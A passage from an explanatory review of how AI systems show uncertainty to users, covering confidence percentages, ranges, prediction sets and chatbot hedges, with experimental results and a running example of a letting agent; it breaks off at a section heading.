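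In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told 126 new participants whether the system's confidence was too high, too low or about right. They also gave feedback on each practice case and on the system's overall performance. About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated system now recognised the error, and those with the overconfident system accepted fewer wrong suggestions. But they also rejected more right ones, and the final results did not significantly improve. People trusted both the system's confidence figures and its predictions less, although the predictions were as accurate as before. Ideally, they would have subtracted about 10 points from each percentage and otherwise used the system as before.

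With enough practice, people may learn to correct for misleading confidence percentages. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants adapted to overconfident and underconfident AI systems, and even to one where higher confidence meant lower accuracy. To do this, people have to compare stated confidence with outcomes over many cases and learn how often the system is right at each stated percentage. A correction learned on familiar cases could still mislead a user on unfamiliar ones.

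### Rejecting confident accusations

The content of a prediction can also affect how people react to its confidence. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, December 2025) reports an experiment in which 373 people judged whether written statements about events such as operations and car accidents were true. Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious lie detector, which participants believed to be right either 54 or 89 per cent of the time. The detector rated each statement from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants answered on the same scale.

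On average, participants moved "lie" verdicts 19 points towards "truth", but moved "truth" verdicts only 5 points towards "lie". The more confident a "lie" verdict was, the further they moved away from it. This hurt their results with the more accurate detector. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.90 alone, while the people using it scored 0.76. With the less accurate detector, people scored 0.57, not significantly better than the detector's own 0.54.

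The researchers suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to accuse anyone of lying. Participants who thought they were better than the detector at spotting lies also disagreed with its verdicts more. However, the study's measure of disagreement exaggerates the role of the detector's confidence. Someone who ignored the detector and answered +10 every time would be 15 points from a verdict of −5 and 55 points from one of −45, so their measured disagreement would grow with the detector's confidence even though they never reacted to it.

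The researchers also assigned the confidence levels at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one. The drop from 0.90 to 0.76 is solid evidence that people discarded good advice, but whether they did so because of the high confidence is less clear. The asymmetry between the two verdicts is probably more useful to designers of fraud or plagiarism detectors, because a percentage may have less influence when acting on it means accusing someone.

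### Ranges and curves around a number

For a quantity such as rent, software can show a range or a full curve of likely values. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, tested curves on a task much like the letting agent's. Their 190 participants estimated the monthly rents of seven flats in Cambridge, Massachusetts, saw a model's prediction, and then revised their estimates. One group saw only the predicted rent. Each of the others saw it with one of four curves, which the researchers had drawn by hand:

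- a narrow bell curve, with 95 per cent of its area within about $160 of the prediction
- a wide bell curve, where the same share lay within about $490
- a lopsided curve with a long tail of high rents
- a curve with two humps, which put very little probability on the predicted rent itself.

A sensible user would follow the prediction most closely when the probability curve is narrow. When the curve has two humps, the prediction is the midpoint between two more likely values. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a car that will probably sell for either $17,000 or $23,000. A prediction of $20,000 would be accurate on average, but the car is unlikely to sell for that price.

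Yet people who saw any of the curves gave final estimates an average of $49 closer to the model's than people who saw none. Estimates were closest with the narrow curve, but the differences between the five groups were only marginally significant. However, the 52 people with a strong background in machine learning revised their estimates most when the curve was narrow, and about as much with the other curves as with no curve. This result is tentative because each group included only 8 to 15 of them.

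The experiment measured agreement with the model, not accuracy, so it cannot show whether the curves improved people's estimates. The effect is also less certain because the groups did not differ significantly in how far people revised their estimates. The curve may have increased agreement by repeating the prediction, which was marked by a line in the middle. If the effect is real, a designer who adds a wide range as a warning about the 250-square-metre flat could move the agent slightly closer to 4,150.

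McGrath and colleagues describe a later study that suggests the opposite, which Leffrang and Müller ran partly in response to an early version of the rent study. Participants saw forecasts of how many hospital beds Covid-19 patients would occupy, and they were less willing to follow a forecast when the chart made its uncertainty more prominent. A faint curve behind a bold number may therefore have a different effect from a broad band that dominates the chart.

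Professionals can misread ranges too. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues built software that forecasts staff absences and demand for care on a hospital ward, and tested it with nurses and shift planners (*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, 2026). The forecasts came with ranges meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. Users often misinterpreted these ranges and felt less confident in their decisions because of them. Lower confidence can help when a forecast is uncertain, but only if people understand where the uncertainty lies.

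### Forecasts where the user knows the stakes

The clearest benefits of showing uncertainty come from experiments on weather and public transport, several of which McGrath and colleagues review. In a game by Roulston and colleagues, players used a snow forecast to decide when to salt roads. They made more money when the forecast included error bars, but adding explicit probabilities brought no further improvement. In a farming game by Greis and colleagues, players also earned more when the weather forecast showed its uncertainty, and they did best with a display simpler than the full probability curve.

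In these games the player knows what each mistake costs, and that makes a probability easy to use. Suppose that salting a town's roads costs 1,000 and an icy night on unsalted roads costs 5,000. Salting is worthwhile if

probability of ice × 5,000 > 1,000

or in other words if the probability is above 20 per cent. A forecast of one degree above freezing looks safe. But if forecasts are typically off by two degrees and the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of frost is about 31 per cent, so the town should salt. The single number hides this, and even a rough error bar reveals it. The letting agent's decision is harder because she has to choose a price, and she may not know what it costs to ask too much.

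Fernandes and colleagues tested several ways of showing the uncertainty in a bus's arrival time. People's decisions improved with practice whichever display they used, and were most consistent when they used a quantile dotplot. This plot might show the possible arrival times as 20 dots, each standing for a 1 in 20 chance. If three dots lie before 8:05, someone who reaches the stop at 8:05 has a 15 per cent chance of having missed the bus. Users can count the dots, which is easier than judging the area under a curve.

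Frequencies may also help with yes-or-no predictions. Rollwagen and colleagues describe a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues in which expressing the model's uncertainty as a frequency helped people rely on the model more appropriately and favour their first impression less. People's age and familiarity with statistics affected the results. The census experiment also used frequencies, but final accuracy did not improve, so the format can't make up for a lack of independent knowledge.

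All these displays, including the dotplot, can mislead if the forecast's uncertainty is wrong, however clearly they show it. If tonight's forecast is three degrees above freezing with a typical error of two degrees, the chance of frost is 7 per cent and the town leaves the roads unsalted. But if this kind of weather is rare in the model's training data and the typical error is really five degrees, the chance of frost is 27 per cent and the town should salt them.

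### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

The evidence is mixed on whether people will stop using a model that reports uncertainty, as organisations may worry. Zhou and colleagues, as summarised by McGrath and colleagues, found that showing a range around an estimate increased trust, but only when people were under little mental strain. In the speed-dating experiment, participants reported about the same trust in a model whether its confidence was high or low. Both results concern reported trust, and the speed-dating experiment also showed how far this can differ from what people do.

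Trust fell most clearly in Li and colleagues' second experiment, where participants learned that the system's stated confidence did not match its accuracy. This suggests that people may lose more trust when they discover that a confidence figure is wrong than when they see a low one. That would be another reason to check the figures on new data before showing them.

Some loss of trust may be worthwhile. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a study by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which 17 people without special training used a decision aid to judge house prices. Seeing how uncertain the model was led them to think more analytically and over-rely on it less. The study is too small to show how large or common this effect is.

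### Prediction sets on corrupted photographs

A prediction set conveys uncertainty through its length. The room classifier's prediction is less uncertain when it lists only "kitchen" than when it lists "kitchen, bathroom, bedroom". However, the set does not show which label is most likely. The classifier would list "kitchen, bathroom" whether it gave them probabilities of 70 and 25 per cent or 48 and 47 per cent. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that there is no single best way for a person to use such a set, and that it is still unclear how sets affect decisions compared with other displays.

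Zhang and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment for unfamiliar cases. They recruited 600 people and analysed 599. Each person labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels with the help of a search tool, and earned 25 cents for each correct answer. Four of the photographs were clean. The other 12 were OOD cases, which the researchers had corrupted with blur, snow or frost at the highest setting. About 150 people used each of four displays:

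- no prediction
- the model's top label with its percentage
- the top ten labels with their percentages
- a prediction set built for 95 per cent coverage, with the likeliest labels first but no percentages.

Over all 16 photographs, people were right 41 per cent of the time without predictions, and 63, 64 and 66 per cent of the time with the three displays. Seeing a prediction therefore mattered far more than its format. Accuracy differed much more between formats on particular kinds of photograph.

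The researchers classed the photographs as easy or hard by how much probability the model gave the true label, and then divided them by the size of the prediction set. The table shows the results for hard corrupted photographs, along with how often each display included the true label.

| Display | Smaller sets (average 30 labels): true label on display | Smaller sets: people right | Larger sets (average 91 labels): true label on display | Larger sets: people right |
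|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| Top label | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Top ten labels | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

With the smaller sets, the top label was always wrong, and people who saw it did worse than people with no help, although the margins of error overlap slightly. Seeing the prediction set nearly doubled accuracy compared with no help. With the larger sets, the list of ten lowered accuracy the most, by 22 percentage points compared with no help. It left out the right answer for eight in ten photographs. The prediction set nearly always contained the right answer but neither helped nor hurt, evidently because finding one label among 91 is about as hard as thinking of it.

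Set size alone does not explain the difference between the two groups of photographs. People without help were right more than twice as often on the photographs with larger sets, so those photographs must have been easier for humans, though not for the model. Each group also contained only ten photographs, so a different selection might have produced different numbers.

On easy corrupted photographs the order was reversed. People were right 90 per cent of the time with the top label, 86 per cent with the top ten and 80 per cent with the set. The top label was always correct on these photographs, so showing anything more could only distract. People did worse with the sets than with the lists of ten, even though the sets contained the answer just as often and were sometimes shorter. The percentages beside the ten labels may have helped people choose.

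A designer might therefore want to show one label for easy photographs and a set for hard ones, but the software would have to tell them apart without the true labels, which the researchers used to sort them. Set size is only a rough substitute. Among corrupted photographs, the easy group with larger sets averaged 28 labels per set and the hard group with smaller sets averaged 30, although the best display differed between them.

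The experiment also favoured prediction sets, because the sets for the chosen photographs still contained the true label for at least 90 per cent of the photographs in every group. Coverage was about 80 per cent in other selections the researchers tried, and only 72 per cent across all the photographs with glass blur. A real shift can be worse, as with the photograph of the garage. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a long set would still be useful if it often lacked the right answer.

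People may not compensate for such failures on their own. For corrupted photographs, the share of people who chose all their answers from the model's suggestions was 48 per cent with prediction sets, 25 per cent with ten labels and 3 per cent with one label. A single wrong label is often obviously wrong, and it sent people to the search tool, while a long list usually contains something plausible.

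### Shorter sets on familiar cases

Sets did better in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024). The main experiment had 450 participants, 50 for each combination of three tasks and three displays. People identified objects shown for about a fifth of a second, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. They saw no prediction, the model's top three labels, or a prediction set whose length varied. The researchers matched the top-three lists and the prediction sets so that both contained the true label about equally often.

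People were significantly more accurate with prediction sets than with three labels in all three tasks. For emotions, they were right 59 per cent of the time with sets and 55 per cent with three labels. The sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 labels and helped most when they contained only one. When the researchers made the emotion sets slightly longer without changing the model, accuracy fell to 57 per cent. The sets did not consistently save time.

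This is consistent with the results on corrupted photographs. Participants here chose from 10 or 20 labels instead of 1,000, and a set of two is easy to use. All the cases were in-distribution. The trial also had no group that saw a single label with a percentage, the display that did best on easy photographs in the other experiment. In two of the three tasks, the model's top label was right more often than the people who used its sets, so those tasks would not need a person if accuracy were the only goal.

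Two details of the trial suggest how sets could go wrong under distribution shift. The model was bad at recognising a few kinds of object, including bandages, batteries and buckets, and people tended to do worse on these with its sets than without them. The average coverage hid this problem, as it does for the agency's very large flats. Participants also relied on sets about as often as the stated coverage suggested they should. They were told that the sets for objects contained the answer 94 per cent of the time, and they picked from the set in 95 per cent of cases. That is sensible while the stated figure is accurate, but if coverage fell to 72 per cent and the screen still showed 94, people who behaved the same way would often pick from sets that did not contain the answer.

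### Requiring people to choose from the set

Some systems do not let people choose an answer outside the set. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) reports that, in work by Straitouri and colleagues, people were more accurate under this rule than when they could choose any label. Cresswell and colleagues point out that the first of those studies used simulated experts. A later study by Straitouri and Rodriguez, however, tested people on a task with 16 labels. According to Zhang and colleagues, the later result applies when the model is well calibrated, because the user then benefits from the coverage guarantee.

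Requiring people to choose from the prediction set limits how accurate they can be. If the sets contain the true label 95 per cent of the time, even a perfect user will be wrong in 5 per cent of cases. If a shift in the data reduces coverage to 72 per cent, that error rate rises to 28 per cent. For example, someone looking at a photograph of a garage would have to choose a wrong label, such as "kitchen", if the set left out "garage". A designer who expects unfamiliar cases should therefore let people give an answer outside the set.

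### Matching the display to the task

The type of prediction limits the choice of display. A range only works when the prediction is a quantity, and a prediction set is of little use when there are only two possible answers, since it can only contain one or both. The table compares the main options.

| Display | What it has helped with | How it can fail under distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with a percentage | Following the model more when it is surer; labelling photographs on which its top label is right | Confidence stays high while accuracy falls, and few people notice; a wrong label can leave people worse off than no help |
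| Range or error bars | Decisions with known costs, such as when to salt roads | The range stays too narrow, as it does for the 250-square-metre flat |
| Full curve | No clear gain in accuracy; people with a machine-learning background may respond to its width | Even a wide curve may draw people towards a wrong prediction |
| Frequency plot | Consistent decisions about when to catch a bus | The dots show the wrong probabilities just as clearly as the right ones |
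| List of fixed length | Labelling hard photographs when the answer is usually on the list | The list gets no longer when the model is unsure, so the right answer drops off without warning |
| Prediction set | Choosing between 10 or 20 labels; labelling hard corrupted photographs when the set is not too long | Coverage falls below the stated rate; very long sets are no better than no help; the set cannot contain an answer for which the model has no label |

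## Wording uncertainty in a chatbot's answer

Rent software can show a percentage or a range beside each prediction, but a chatbot answers in sentences, so it usually expresses doubt through hedges such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". Suppose the letting agent asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord in her country must give a tenant. It answers two months, but the law changed last year and the right answer is now three.

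A hedge on that answer helps the agent only if the model's internal uncertainty is higher for answers that are more likely to be wrong, the chatbot's words reflect that uncertainty, and she infers roughly the right probability from those words. If the model's internal confidence is 50 per cent but the reply uses "very likely", which she takes to mean 85 per cent, she has little reason to look up the law.

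### When the model's uncertainty is a poor guide

Language models write in small pieces of text called tokens and calculate a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can treat the probability of the letter the model picks as its internal confidence. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 versions of open models and found this measure fairly well calibrated, with an average expected calibration error of 0.11. But chatbot users rarely supply a list of options. When some of the models wrote their own answers, the average probability of the answer's tokens had a calibration error of 0.54, because this average mostly reflects how fluent the text is.

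Internal uncertainty can also fail to reflect particular kinds of error. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model has to pick it out of 24. Vaguer descriptions increased both the models' errors and their uncertainty. Adding similar-looking pieces raised errors from 19 to 50 per cent but barely changed uncertainty. The models tended to pick one of the look-alikes, with almost as much confidence as when they picked the right piece. A chatbot could confuse the tenancy laws of two similar countries in the same way.

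### When the words leave the uncertainty out

A model's internal confidence can be informative without affecting what it writes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information fails to reach readers. In their first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its usual explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini.

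The researchers compared readers' estimates with the models' internal confidence in two ways. The calibration gap is the difference in their calibration error, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. On a discrimination scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and readers' estimates scored about 0.6. On the multiple-choice questions, readers' errors were mostly overestimates of the models' accuracy.

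Newer models also hedge poorly unless told to. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used a small model trained on people's ratings to convert the hedges in models' answers into probabilities. On one set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-5 mini's ordinary wording separated right from wrong answers with a score of only 0.54. Telling the model to hedge when unsure raised the score to 0.60 and cut the calibration error from 0.25 to 0.21. When the researchers asked for a numerical confidence rating instead, the score was 0.74, so the model had information about its errors that its sentences did not convey. But the ratings were less well calibrated than the hedges, with an error of 0.32.

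A chatbot's answer can also be wrong when it is strongly worded. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models answer 7,494 questions in each of five languages and include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. When GPT-4o used a phrase such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11 per cent of the time in English and 15 to 18 per cent of the time in French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was wrong in 38 per cent of its strongly worded English answers and 77 per cent of its German ones.

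### What readers take from a hedge

Readers react strongly to wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers with different openings, including 4 per cent for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96 per cent for "I am certain it's". The figure was 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68 per cent for "I'm fairly sure it's", although the two phrases look interchangeable. All the listed figures are multiples of 4, which would fit about 25 judgements per phrase, so this 16-point gap could partly be chance.

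According to Rathi and colleagues, people rely even more on answers that express neither confidence nor doubt than on answers that claim certainty. This matters because models rarely hedge unprompted.

Readers interpret an uncertainty phrase as a range of probabilities rather than one exact value. Terranova and colleagues asked people in seven languages for the lowest and highest probability that each phrase suggested. The average range was narrowest in Italian, at 22 percentage points, and widest in Hindi, at 29. Compared with English readers, Italian and Hindi readers gave higher probabilities to the least certain phrases, and Japanese readers gave lower probabilities to the most certain ones. These differences are tentative because the study had only seven to ten readers per language.

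Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages. They showed them the opening of a chatbot's answer, worded with more or less certainty, in that language or in English, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on strongly worded answers 79 per cent of the time in Japanese and 66 per cent in English. They also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese, where hedging is more common in ordinary speech and so may signal less doubt.

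This can be consistent with the lower probabilities Japanese readers gave in the other study, because someone can think a phrase sounds less than certain and still consider it a normal way to give a reliable answer.

Rathi and colleagues estimate the danger by multiplying the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong by the share that people rely on. For GPT-4o, this gives about 12 per cent in Japanese and 7 per cent in English. The difference shows that designers cannot assume that a translated hedge will have the same effect. Japanese users may not accept more errors overall, however, because the calculation leaves out how often strong wording occurs, and GPT-4o used it less in Japanese.

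Models and people also use the same phrases differently. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew on decades of psychology research to collect the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases. "Toss-up", for example, means 50 per cent and "definite" means 99 per cent. They then used these values to predict which answers from two models were right. The predictions were better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics.

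Models often use words like "possible" when they are much more certain than a person using the same word would be, so a reader would trust the answer too little. Duan and colleagues solve this for software by learning a numerical value for each phrase from how often the model is right when it uses that phrase. This does not help people, who read "possible" in its ordinary sense.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

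Steyvers and colleagues tested whether better wording could close the gaps. In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations in which the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. Some explanations were long, some were short, and some gave no reasons. Readers' confidence followed the wording closely.

Readers also had more confidence in answers with longer explanations. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34. But readers were no better at telling which answers were right when the explanations were longer. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the hedge.

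The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the explanation a person had seen fit a rule. For GPT-3.5, the rule was "not sure" for confidence up to 65 per cent, "somewhat sure" up to 75 per cent and "sure" above that.

| Model | Calibration error: internal confidence | Readers, usual wording | Readers, matched wording | Discrimination: internal confidence | Readers, usual wording | Readers, matched wording |
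|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Matched wording narrowed both gaps for all three models. The results somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings they used to measure it. But when they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers of GPT-3.5's answers still did better with matched wording than with its usual wording.

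On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and the matched wording did not make these answers more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model's answers. When people in these experiments replaced the model's answer with their own, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Like a low percentage beside a prediction, the hedge showed them that the answer was doubtful but not what to choose instead.

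Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built a system that does the matching automatically. It works in four steps:

1. The system estimates how confident the original answer sounds, or uses another signal such as token probabilities.
2. It corrects this estimate with a formula fitted on questions whose answers are known.
3. It looks up hedges that convey the corrected level of confidence.
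4. A language model rewrites the answer with those hedges.

Calibration error fell by up to 58 per cent on questions like those used to fit the formula. Nobody knows yet whether human readers would benefit as much, because language models scored how confident each phrase and answer sounded. Like temperature scaling, the formula may fail on unfamiliar questions.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

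People may make better use of a hedge when they can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search assistant. The researchers had adapted these answers from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

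One group saw answers with no hedges. In a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers randomly chose which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The table gives their estimates.

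| Group | People | Agreed with the AI's answer | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 114 | 58% | 74% | 78% | 65% |
| AI, no hedges | 104 | 81% | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 92 | 75% | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 94 | 78% | 68% | 89% | 40% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the chatbot and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller, nonsignificant effects in the same direction. Neither kind fully undid the harm from wrong answers, since people without AI still did best on those questions.

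Random hedges could raise accuracy because half of the AI's answers were wrong and an internet search often found the right one. About 93 per cent of the people without AI searched, compared with 19 per cent of those who saw answers without hedges. In the first-person group, people searched more often after a hedged answer (34 per cent) than after an unhedged one (23 per cent). When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, this group still answered correctly 44 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the group that never saw hedges, so the hedges may have made people more careful in general.

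The experiment is weaker evidence that first-person hedges are better than impersonal ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. The clearest difference was that people in the first-person group were less willing to use the assistant again. They also more often attributed the assistant's uncertainty to its limits (21 per cent, against 7 per cent in the impersonal group), while the impersonal group more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question. A few participants thought the assistant was hedging to avoid liability, which would give them no reason to doubt a particular answer.

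The figures for individual answers show why random hedging would be a poor policy for a better assistant. An impersonal hedge lowered people's accuracy from 94.8 to 83.1 per cent when the AI was right, a loss of 11.7 points. It raised accuracy from 32.8 to 48.0 per cent when the AI was wrong, a gain of 15.2 points. At those rates, hedging an answer helps only if the chance that it is wrong is above

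11.7 / (11.7 + 15.2) ≈ 43 per cent

A chatbot that is wrong 10 per cent of the time and hedges at random would make its users less accurate on the answers it hedges.

### Hedges that fall on the wrong answers

Poelitz and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that hedging makes people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. That claim fits the results for impersonal hedges but not the main result for first-person hedges. It also fits a comparison within the first-person group, where people were about equally accurate on hedged and unhedged answers (76 and 74 per cent). An experiment that Poelitz and colleagues ran themselves provides better evidence that hedging can lower acceptance without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

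They showed 210 people in the United Kingdom recorded conversations from the puzzle task, in which GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece only 36 per cent of the time. Participants knew which piece the model was supposed to pick and had to decide whether to accept its move. Most could not see the piece it had actually chosen. The researchers varied what they saw:

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
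|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. When the researchers hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, people rejected most of the wrong ones and still accepted most of the right ones. They did about as well as people who could see the board. But no real chatbot could place its hedges this way, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose which moves to hedge.

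A real system would have to rely on the model's own uncertainty, as in the fourth row of the table. The model was asked for probabilities across all the available pieces, rather than a single probability, and the hedge appeared when these were spread widely enough. Of the hedged moves, 69 per cent were wrong, compared with about 64 per cent of all moves, so the hedges were placed little better than at random. Compared with the description alone, they lowered acceptance of right moves by 18 points and of wrong moves by only 7. Neither change was statistically significant, so the experiment does not prove that these hedges did harm, but they worked significantly worse than well-placed hedges with the same wording.

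### Why chatbots hedge too little

Scoring rules can reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On 100 questions with four options each, a model that knows none of the answers would score 25 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". If the test deducted a third of a point for each wrong answer, guessing would earn 25 − 75/3 = 0 points on average. A grader that checks only the final answer also gives no credit for an appropriate hedge. Developers who pick the model version that scores highest on such tests will tend to favour guessing.

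People's preferences may add to the problem. Developers train chatbots partly on ratings of their answers, and Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this makes explanations too convincing, because people prefer long and detailed ones. Poelitz and colleagues summarise *Relying on the Unreliable* as arguing that this training also penalises expressions of uncertainty. Another possible cause of overly convincing explanations, according to Steyvers and colleagues, is that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it.

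Terranova and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning made the models' internal confidence less well calibrated but improved the calibration of the confidence they expressed in words or numbers.

One way to measure guessing is to calculate how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it does not answer correctly. Two models can differ widely on this rate even when the same share of the answers they give is wrong. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 12 of the other 20, a rate of 60 per cent. Another answers 40 correctly and guesses on 6 of the other 60, a rate of 10 per cent. In both cases, about 13 per cent of the answers that users receive are wrong. The second model declines far more often, which protects users on questions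 beyond its knowledge but leaves them with fewer answers. The rate also does not measure whether a model hedges its guesses.

### One answer in four wordings

The chatbot's reply to the letting agent is right that notice must be in writing but wrong about the notice period. The table shows four ways to word the reply.

| Wording | Reply | Experimental support | Reasonable guess |
|---|---|---|---|
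| Flat | "The landlord must give two months' notice in writing." | People rely heavily on unhedged answers, even wrong ones | She will not check the period |
| Blanket disclaimer | The flat reply, followed by "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." | None from the experiments above | She will stop noticing a sentence that appears under every reply |
| Hedge on the doubtful claim | "The landlord must give notice in writing. I'm not sure about the period, but I think it's two months." | First-person hedges can reduce over-reliance; hedges work much better when they fall on errors | She will doubt the period and still trust the rest |
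| Hedge with a reason and a check | "The landlord must give notice in writing. I'm not sure about the period. It was two months, but the law may have changed. The housing ministry lists the current period." | Some people search more after a hedge; a precise description helped people reject wrong puzzle moves | The reason and the pointer will make her more likely to check |

The support for the last two wordings is indirect. In both experiments with hedges on some answers, each answer made a single claim, so the experiments cannot show whether readers limit their doubt to one part of a longer reply. The precise descriptions in the puzzle task helped because participants knew which piece they wanted and could compare the description with it. But the agent does not know the current law, so she needs somewhere to look it up.

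Adding a reason is also risky, because longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at judging the answers. The reason should be short and tied to something the user can check. The last two wordings also work only if the model is uncertain about the right part of the answer. If everything in its training data gives two months as the current rule, its internal confidence may be high, and a chatbot whose wording matches that confidence will give the agent the flat reply.

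## Deciding when to warn the user or withhold the prediction

When software hedges or shows a low percentage, the user still sees the doubtful answer. A designer has two stronger options for a case like the 250-square-metre flat. The software can show its prediction of 4,150 with a warning that it has no records of flats that large, or it can withhold the prediction and leave the agent to price the flat herself. Most machine-learning software does neither. Rabanser and colleagues note that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently, whereas ordinary programs often raise an error when they receive the wrong type of input.

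### Comparing the cost of an error with the cost of a review

Suppose the agency can either use a prediction as it stands or have someone price the flat without it. Let p be the chance that the prediction is right, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. Using the prediction costs (1 − p) × E on average. The software should show it only if that is less than R, or in other words if

p > 1 − R / E

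If an error costs 100 and a review costs 10, the threshold is a 0.90 chance of being right. Accepting a prediction with a 0.95 chance of being right costs 5 on average, so the agency saves 5 by not reviewing it. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) traces this approach to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to make a prediction.

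The rule fails if p is wrong. Suppose the software gives p as 0.95 for very large flats but is right about only 70 per cent of them. It still shows those predictions, because 0.95 is above the threshold, and each one costs 30 on average, whereas a review would have cost 10. Raising the threshold to 0.97 would withhold these predictions, but it would also withhold every ordinary prediction with a genuine 0.95 chance of being right, at an average loss of 5 each. The software therefore needs a separate check for cases unlike its training data.

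The cost of a review has to include the reviewer's own mistakes. A review cost of 10 might consist of 4 for the reviewer's time and 6 for a 6 per cent chance of an error that costs 100. If reviewers get 30 per cent of very large flats wrong, reviewing one costs 4 + 30 = 34, and the threshold for showing the prediction falls to 0.66. Showing a prediction that is right 70 per cent of the time is cheaper, at 30. Low accuracy on unfamiliar cases therefore justifies withholding a prediction only if reviewers are more accurate than the model on those cases, by enough to offset the cost of their time.

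The rule assumes that users adopt whatever the software shows, but often they treat a prediction as advice and decide for themselves. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, derive a rule for this situation. For each kind of case, they define the value of showing the advice as

(people's error rate without it) − (people's error rate with it)

They prove that software with a limited number of chances to show advice should use them where this value is highest, and never where it is negative. If agents misprice 30 per cent of very large flats on their own and 45 per cent after seeing a prediction, the value is −15 points, so the software should withhold the prediction.

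Giacchetta and colleagues tested the rule on decisions that people had already made about whether emails were fraudulent. People were right about 79 per cent of the time without a model's advice and 76 per cent of the time with advice on every email. When advice came only with emails selected by the rule, at most 30 per cent of all emails, accuracy reached about 81 per cent. Giving advice on the emails that a classifier found most uncertain never led to higher accuracy than giving none, because uncertainty measures how hard a case is rather than whether advice will help.

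In two new experiments with 545 people, the researchers compared the rule with letting people choose when to ask for advice. The rule improved results on noisy photographs (80 against 77 per cent) but not on emails (82 against 83 per cent), where people were less likely to follow advice they had not requested. To estimate the value of advice, a designer needs records of people deciding similar cases both with and without it, which are unlikely to exist for OOD cases.

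### How many warnings are real

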